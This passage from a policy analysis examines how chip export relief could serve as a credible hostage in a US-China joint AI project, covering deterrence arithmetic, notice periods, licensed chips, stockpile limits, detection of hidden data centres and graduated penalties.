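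Rulers once dealt with this problem by exchanging hostages, an idea the economist Oliver Williamson applied to business. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he described a credible threat as a one-sided attempt to gain an advantage, and a credible commitment as part of an exchange in which both sides do something to protect the relationship. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to undo. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he argued that companies mostly protect their contracts through private arrangements rather than the courts. The United States and China would also have to rely on arrangements they made themselves.

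China's future chip supply would serve as a hostage that the United States could withhold if China broke the deal. A good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it but nearly worthless to the side that holds it, since otherwise the holder would be tempted to keep it. Many American officials would see some benefit in cutting off chips even if China kept every promise, because they would like to slow down Chinese AI. To reassure Beijing, the United States would need to stand to lose something of its own if it cut off the supply without cause.

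Washington already risks losing Chinese minerals if it orders a cutoff, but that risk might also deter it from punishing a real breach. The threat of losing inspections might be a better deterrent. If a wrongful cutoff let China send the project's inspectors home, Washington would lose its best view of Chinese AI. But this would not deter a president who thought the inspectors were useless. China could also threaten toolmakers' service centres on its territory, though the loss would fall on the companies rather than the officials who ordered the cutoff.

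Each side must also believe that the other would carry out its threats. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule but a week later extended the suspension of its gallium ban, which probably made its next threat less convincing.

### What would reassure Beijing, and at what cost?

China could ask for a minimum notice period, protection for existing contracts or a reserve of chips on its own territory. Each would keep China supplied for a while after the relief ended, whether or not it had cheated. The table assumes that China imports 500,000 chips a year at a steady rate.

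| Reassurance | Chips China would still have after a breach, beyond those already in use |
| --- | --- |
| No cutoff during a 65-day dispute procedure, as in the Iran deal | 89,000 |
| 90 days' notice | 123,000 |
| Protection for contracts with delivery within 270 days, as American farmers got in 1982 | Up to 370,000 |
| A reserve in China equal to a year's imports | 500,000 |

A defector could get more chips by ordering early. If it doubled its orders during a 90-day notice period and suppliers could fill them, it would receive about 247,000 chips.

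The extra chips would matter most in the early years. If China left after one year, the contract protection could raise its stock from 500,000 chips to 870,000. If it left after four, its stock would grow from 2 million to 2.37 million, an increase of less than a fifth.

Notice periods may protect buyers less than they appear to. The November rule gave data centres 90 days to obtain licences. Within about ten days, however, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. A cloud company executive complained that no one knew how to apply for a licence. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that Nvidia had also cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July. A promise of notice would therefore give China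 little protection unless suppliers had to keep delivering during the notice period.

A chip reserve on its own soil would convince China much more than relief that can be withdrawn, because Washington could not take the chips back. That would also make the reserve dangerous, because if China left or broke the project, it could train a large model on those chips within months.

The members could agree not to reimpose controls until an independent panel had found a violation, so that a US president could not cut off chips just to gain leverage in a trade dispute. If the panel judged correctly, this could protect China from unjustified cutoffs without shielding it from the consequences of a violation. But a panel that demanded strong proof would often miss a concealed violation, and relief would continue while it deliberated unless suppliers could pause deliveries.

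If the United States agreed to pay compensation for mistakes, it could cut off chips immediately and pay China later if the accusation proved wrong. At $30,000 a chip, a year's supply of 500,000 would cost $15 billion. Having to pay that much might stop a president from using chips as leverage over tariffs, but probably not one who believed that China was building a dangerous system. Beijing would have reason to doubt that Congress would ever approve the payment, so the United States would probably have to deposit the money with a third party in advance. Even then, China could not use it to buy advanced chips if nobody would sell them. China would also deny a real violation and claim the money, which could make a president with uncertain evidence hesitate to cut off the chips.

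### Could a chip shortage change China's mind?

Beijing might accept relief without any of these protections if it needed chips badly enough. It changed its H200 policy in the summer of 2026, even though the US could still revoke the licences as easily as before. Demand for computing had changed, and Chinese developers were trying to keep up with American models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export control lawyer, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

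The shortage had worsened by late November. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that Nvidia had supplied 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that about 30% of the computing available to Chinese companies came from the overseas data centres that the new American rule threatened. China's leading laboratories still relied heavily on Nvidia chips to train their main models.

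Chinese companies seem willing to risk a cutoff. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. But the Chinese government makes the final decision, and in late November it was still withholding approval for the chips in Hong Kong, although Chinese companies needed them more than ever.

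Analysts quoted by Feng expected the H200 imports to ease the shortage "temporarily" while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that the American restrictions were a "window period to grow ourselves". Beijing would probably use a joint project in the same way, importing enough chips to keep its best laboratories competitive while directing other orders to Huawei and its rivals. China could then accept revocable relief fairly easily, but a cutoff would hurt it less each year.

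The H200 is an imperfect guide, partly because it is an old chip. China might take far more Blackwells or Rubins, which its own companies are further from matching. But a joint project would also require more of China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the American terms for the H200 included testing in the United States, screening by the buyers and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to American customers. None of these terms required Beijing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and it would probably want a firmer promise of supply before agreeing to that.

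## What terms would make the threat of reimposition deter defection?

China would have a reason to keep its promises if it expected to lose more by defecting than it would gain. In symbols, the threat of renewed controls deters defection when

p × V > G

Here p is the probability that the controls return and stay in force. V is the value of the future supplies that China would lose and could not replace. G is what China would gain by defecting, including anything it gains before the other members find out.

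For a concealed violation, p is the probability that the other members detect it, decide to act, and then keep the controls in place despite lobbying and mineral embargoes. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, p is only about 51%. An open withdrawal doesn't need to be detected, so p would be 64%.

V excludes chips China already has, unless the other members can switch them off. It also falls as China gets better at making its own. G is the hardest to estimate, because it might be a military AI system, a lead over the United States or freedom from inspectors. If Chinese leaders believed that one secret training run would give them a decisive advantage, no supply of chips would be valuable enough to deter them. The condition is therefore more useful for comparing possible terms than for predicting what China would do.

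### How much could China lose?

As an invented example, suppose the supplies are worth 100 units a year to China and p is one half. The table compares a China that can replace few of them at first with one whose own industry is already strong.

| Year after the cutoff | Weak industry: share replaced | Weak industry: units lost | Strong industry: share replaced | Strong industry: units lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
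| 1 | 20% | 80 | 65% | 35 |
| 2 | 35% | 65 | 80% | 20 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 90% | 10 |
| 4 | 65% | 35 | 95% | 5 |
| 5 | 80% | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Total | | 250 | | 70 |
| Expected loss (half the total) | | 125 | | 35 |

If defecting were worth 60 units to China, the threat would deter it in the first case but not in the second. Better procedures could not close the gap between the two cases, because even if the controls were certain to return, a China with a strong industry would lose only 70 units. That is a little over half of what a China with a weaker industry would expect to lose if the controls had a 50% chance of returning.

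These figures assume that China would keep its supplies if it complied. If it had a 25% chance of losing them anyway, defecting would raise that chance only to 50%. The extra expected loss in the first case would fall from 125 units to about 63, barely enough to deter a defection worth 60.

### How relief changes the next negotiation

Each delivery of chips or machines makes China less dependent on the next one, so it can ask for more in later talks. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this kind of problem mathematically as two states dividing territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both, and the winner takes all the territory. A state with more territory is more likely to win, so a gain in one round strengthens it in the next, and it can't commit to not using that strength.

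In the model, a state that is losing ground usually doesn't fight early, even though waiting leaves it weaker. If a little more territory improves the odds of winning a war only slightly, the state making demands can always make one too small to be worth fighting over, and then make another. These "salami tactics" work slowly, because the other state knows that each concession weakens it. In one version of the model, a state that values the next round at 90% of the present one takes ten rounds to give up as much as it would concede at once if territory had no effect on military strength.

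The outcome of this process depends on how much each gain strengthens a state. If small gains greatly improve the odds of winning, the weaker state eventually loses all or nearly all of its territory. If they improve the odds less, the two sides settle into a rough balance.

War can break out when power is already somewhat unequal and a small concession would suddenly make the recipient much stronger, as when an army gets across a river that had protected its neighbour. The threatened state may then refuse to concede anything. The same can happen if concessions can be made only in large pieces, because a state that cares enough about the future may refuse even the smallest one.

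In a joint AI project, the threatened response would be ending the relief rather than going to war, and it would be far less damaging. The other members might keep approving shipments because no single one was worth a rupture, and their threat to stop would gradually become less credible. A complete production line or an EUV machine would be harder to split into small shipments, so the members could reasonably refuse to sell one even if they were willing to sell chips of equal value.

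Additional computing power might also be more valuable to China the more it already had. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems could take over AI research and produce much more capable successors within months or a few years. If so, a modest increase in computing power might give China a large and lasting advantage.

Fearon's model omits secret cheating and uncertainty about the other state's strength, both of which matter here. It also treats one state's gain in territory as the other's loss, whereas all the members of a joint project could benefit from its research. But it does explain how a series of individually reasonable concessions can leave the side making them much weaker.

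### Licensed chips, sold chips and chipmaking tools

The example can also be used to compare different kinds of relief. Suppose each year's chips last four years and give China 25 units of value a year, so they are worth 100 units when new. After four years of relief, the first year's chips are worn out, and those from the second, third and fourth years have one, two and three years of use left. China's stock is therefore still worth 150 units.

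China would keep those 150 units after defecting if suppliers sold the chips outright, but would lose nearly all of them if the chips needed short, renewable licences. The table assumes that the lock works, that China cannot replace the disabled chips, and that chipmaking tools would move China from the weaker industry in the example to the stronger one.

| Relief | Loss if the controls are certain to return | Expected loss if p is one half |
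| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips sold outright | 250 | 125 |
| Chips on short licences | 400 | 200 |
| Chips sold outright, plus chipmaking tools | 70 | 35 |
| Chips on short licences, plus chipmaking tools | 220 | 110 |

Short licences give the strongest deterrent, but no lock has yet withstood a public test against a state. If the lock had an even chance of holding, licensed chips without tools would produce an expected loss of about 163 units instead of 200, which is still more than for chips sold outright. Computing power rented abroad would have a similar effect without needing a lock. Scher and colleagues suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew.

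Selling chips outright would work reasonably well as long as China's own chips were scarce or much worse than the imported ones. The members could not expect this to last, so they would need to review the sales as Chinese production grew.

Selling China chipmaking tools would weaken the threat to withhold chips as well as the threat to withhold more tools. The other members could recover some leverage by refusing to service the tools, but China's factories would probably decline gradually over several years, so this would add to China's losses mainly in the later years of a cutoff. Selling the tools would make sense only if the other members were confident that China would stay, or if they wanted its factories to grow for some other reason.

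### Small instalments and small stockpiles

If suppliers shipped a year's 500,000 chips in January and China left the project in February, it would already have the whole year's supply. With monthly shipments of about 42,000, it would have at most two months' supply and would give up the other ten. Small instalments therefore reduce what China can gain by timing its exit, and leave suppliers with more chips to withhold. Suppliers could also hold each shipment until inspectors had confirmed that the previous one was installed where China said it would be.

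China's stock of chips would still grow, reaching 2 million after four years whether shipments were monthly or annual.

Some proposals treat stockpiling as a minor problem. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months, so a country would have to keep buying to stay competitive. This argument is good if the members mainly care about who leads in AI, but weaker if they fear a particular dangerous system, because old chips can still train one. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the world total.

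A stockpile limit could cover chips not yet installed, high-bandwidth memory and spare parts for chipmaking machines. The members might, for example, let China hold enough for two months of normal operation. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong in November would be more than a year's supply at the rate assumed here. The limit would have to include Chinese-made parts and memory, since China could otherwise use those and save the imported ones.

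Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is much stricter. It would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The rule applies even to unconnected chips if they are in the same place, so it would seem to cover warehouses as well as data centres.

### What should count as a violation?

Resolution 2231 let a single government start the process of restoring sanctions if it believed Iran had seriously broken its commitments. A similar clause for chips would restore controls quickly, but China would worry that Washington might use it in an unrelated dispute. The members could reassure China by listing what would bring back the controls, such as chips missing from a declared site, an unreported data centre above a certain size, or a large training run that the project had not approved.

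The list should also include refusing to admit inspectors. Otherwise, China could avoid a penalty by blocking the inspections needed to prove a violation. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a government to admit inspectors within 24 hours of receiving an order for a special inspection.

But the order requires the agreement of every member of the draft's Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. China could therefore block an inspection of its own site. The council also makes its other decisions by consensus, so China could presumably stop it from finding a violation. The United States could still respond, because under the draft, governments with credible evidence are expected to try measures such as trade restrictions before using force. It could stop selling chips without China's consent, but it might have to do so without an inspector's report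 to show its allies.

Precise limits also have a drawback, because a government that knows exactly how large an unreported data centre may be can build several just below that size. Scher and colleagues would let technical staff change some limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, unless either government on the council vetoed the change. If China could veto a limit aimed at its own conduct, these emergency changes would help only when both governments saw the same danger.

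### How long can detection and a decision take?

Detection would probably take longer than any other step. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into watching declared facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

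A site of that size would need about four years to match Grok 4's training run if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years the same site could train a comparable model in a little over five months. China could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run.

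Public records would help with the search, but not enough. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located the facilities holding just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, which left hundreds of thousands or millions with no known owner.

If every new chip entered a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Selling to China openly would help, because suppliers would know how many chips they had delivered. But China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need to count those at the factory.

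Current export controls do not provide such checks. They assume that someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale and for what purpose but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, they do not supply the means to do so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year. Some check where a chip is, and others check who has access to it or whether they are using it for a forbidden purpose. BIS, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks, which might later help monitor an international agreement.

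Slow detection would hurt the other members because China would benefit from the violation for longer and could use the time to prepare for a cutoff. In the first case of the example, if a violation stayed hidden for two years while Chinese industry improved at the rate shown in the table, the members could threaten only the losses of the last three years, which total 105 units. At even odds, the expected loss would be about 53 units, less than half of the original 125.

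Deciding what to do should be faster. A 30-day procedure is fairly short compared with the pace of AI progress. At the rates that Epoch AI and Scher and colleagues give, the largest training runs would use about 14% more computing power by the end of the month, and reaching a given level of capability would take about 9% less. AI systems that automated research could make both changes much faster.

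However, thirty days is a long time if China is already using its chips to break the agreement. With 500,000 H200s, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 29 days, so a run that began on the day of the complaint could finish before the members voted. China would also receive 41,000 more chips during the thirty days if deliveries continued.

The members could avoid this by withholding deliveries and chip licences as soon as any member made a formal complaint. If the licences lasted seven days, most of the chips would stop working well before the 30 days were over. If the members rejected the complaint, they would resume deliveries and licensing. Acting on a complaint alone would expose China to false accusations, so the members might allow each government only a few such complaints a year, or require a second government to support each one.

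Scher and colleagues' draft is faster at the start. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The international treaty banning chemical weapons allows ten days for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI. But their draft sets no deadline for the council's ruling, so a dispute between two governments could last for months.

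### Penalties that members would be willing to use

The members would probably hesitate to end all relief over a late report or a few missing chips. If a full cutoff were the only penalty, China could use the kind of salami tactics that Fearon describes, committing many small violations, none serious enough to justify a cutoff.

A small penalty can deter such violations better than a large one if the members are more likely to use it. In the first year of the example, a month's supply is worth about 8 units, nearly 7 of which China could not replace. A 90% chance of losing that month's supply is an expected loss of about 6 units for China, compared with 5 units for a 2% chance of a full cutoff, in which it would lose 250 units.

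The members might withhold one shipment if China filed a report late and stop all deliveries if it turned inspectors away. They could reserve full reimposition of the controls for a secret data centre or a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues' draft likewise lets the council order closer monitoring, make a government give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

China could also decide that a violation was worth a small penalty. If the violation gained it 10 units of value and a missing shipment lost it 7, China would accept the loss and do it again. To prevent this, the members could increase the penalty each time, so that a third or fourth minor violation had the same consequences as a serious one.

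### Laws and allied consent before the first shipment

A law that restored the controls unless the president renewed the relief would make a decision to act more likely. If the chance of that decision rose from 80% to 95%, while the chances of detecting the violation and of keeping the controls in force each stayed at 80%, p would rise from 51% to 61%. Such a law would not help inspectors find a hidden data centre, so money spent on inspection might raise p just as much.

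The allies would also need to act. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each had a 90% chance of restoring their controls on chipmaking tools, and decided independently, the chance that all three would do so would be about 73%. They could raise that chance by passing laws with the same trigger and return date before easing the controls. A later government could still repeal its law, but it would have to do so openly, and it could not wait for the others to move first.

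Restricting some goods would take more governments than restricting others. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so the Dutch government could cut off the supply by itself. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If only the United States restricted it, China might buy from the Korean companies, so South Korea would also have to agree in advance. Belfield thinks an agreement on chips could work with the active participation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they control the most important steps in production.

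### What proposed AI agreements say about leaving

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make a country's access to advanced chips depend on its continued compliance with safety rules, which an international AI agency would set and check. The chip-producing countries would sell large quantities only to countries that passed these checks, and could reconsider a country they had refused if it later complied. The proposal borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear material exports if the receiving country has not accepted international safeguards.

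A country that lost its certification could not buy new chips but would keep the ones it already had. Belfield would eventually add chips that slowed down or stopped without a renewed certificate, though mainly to discourage smuggling. He expects the agency to begin without China, because of mutual hostility and American fears of espionage. He says the agreement could later allow controls on China to be loosened, if China could prove it was following the rules.

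Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose withdrawal terms cover the existing stock. The treaty is meant to halt superintelligence development rather than to build frontier AI jointly, but the terms could apply to either. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable under international supervision.

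This would remove most of the benefit of leaving if the country obeyed, but a government that wanted its chips for a forbidden project would have an obvious reason to refuse. The draft relies on the threat of sanctions, sabotage or even military attack to change that government's mind, and acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. They left this out of the main draft, which uses what they call minimal deterrence methods.

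Scher and Thiergart's survey covers how to check compliance rather than penalties. They see some value in export controls, because keeping AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments an agreement has to include. But they find that most methods for checking compliance need years of further research. If relief began before those methods were ready, inspectors would need much greater physical access to Chinese data centres to compensate.

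Equipment for enforcing a cutoff may not need to satisfy both sides in the way that equipment for verifying an agreement does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that one country could use controls built into chips to enforce its own export rules even if other countries did not trust those controls, though it adds that trust would still be useful. Trust would matter more in a joint project, because China would have to accept the chips before anyone could threaten to disable them.

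Work published in 2026 has dealt more with verification than with what China would receive for joining. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier proposals for AI agreements and found that three included export controls on AI chips and two included controls on chipmaking equipment. Three proposed firmware licences and four proposed switches that could disable chips. They thought the proposals paid too little attention to hidden chips and new chips that escaped monitoring. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, so it does not consider what supply of chips would persuade China to accept such measures, or whether China's suppliers would be willing to cut it off.
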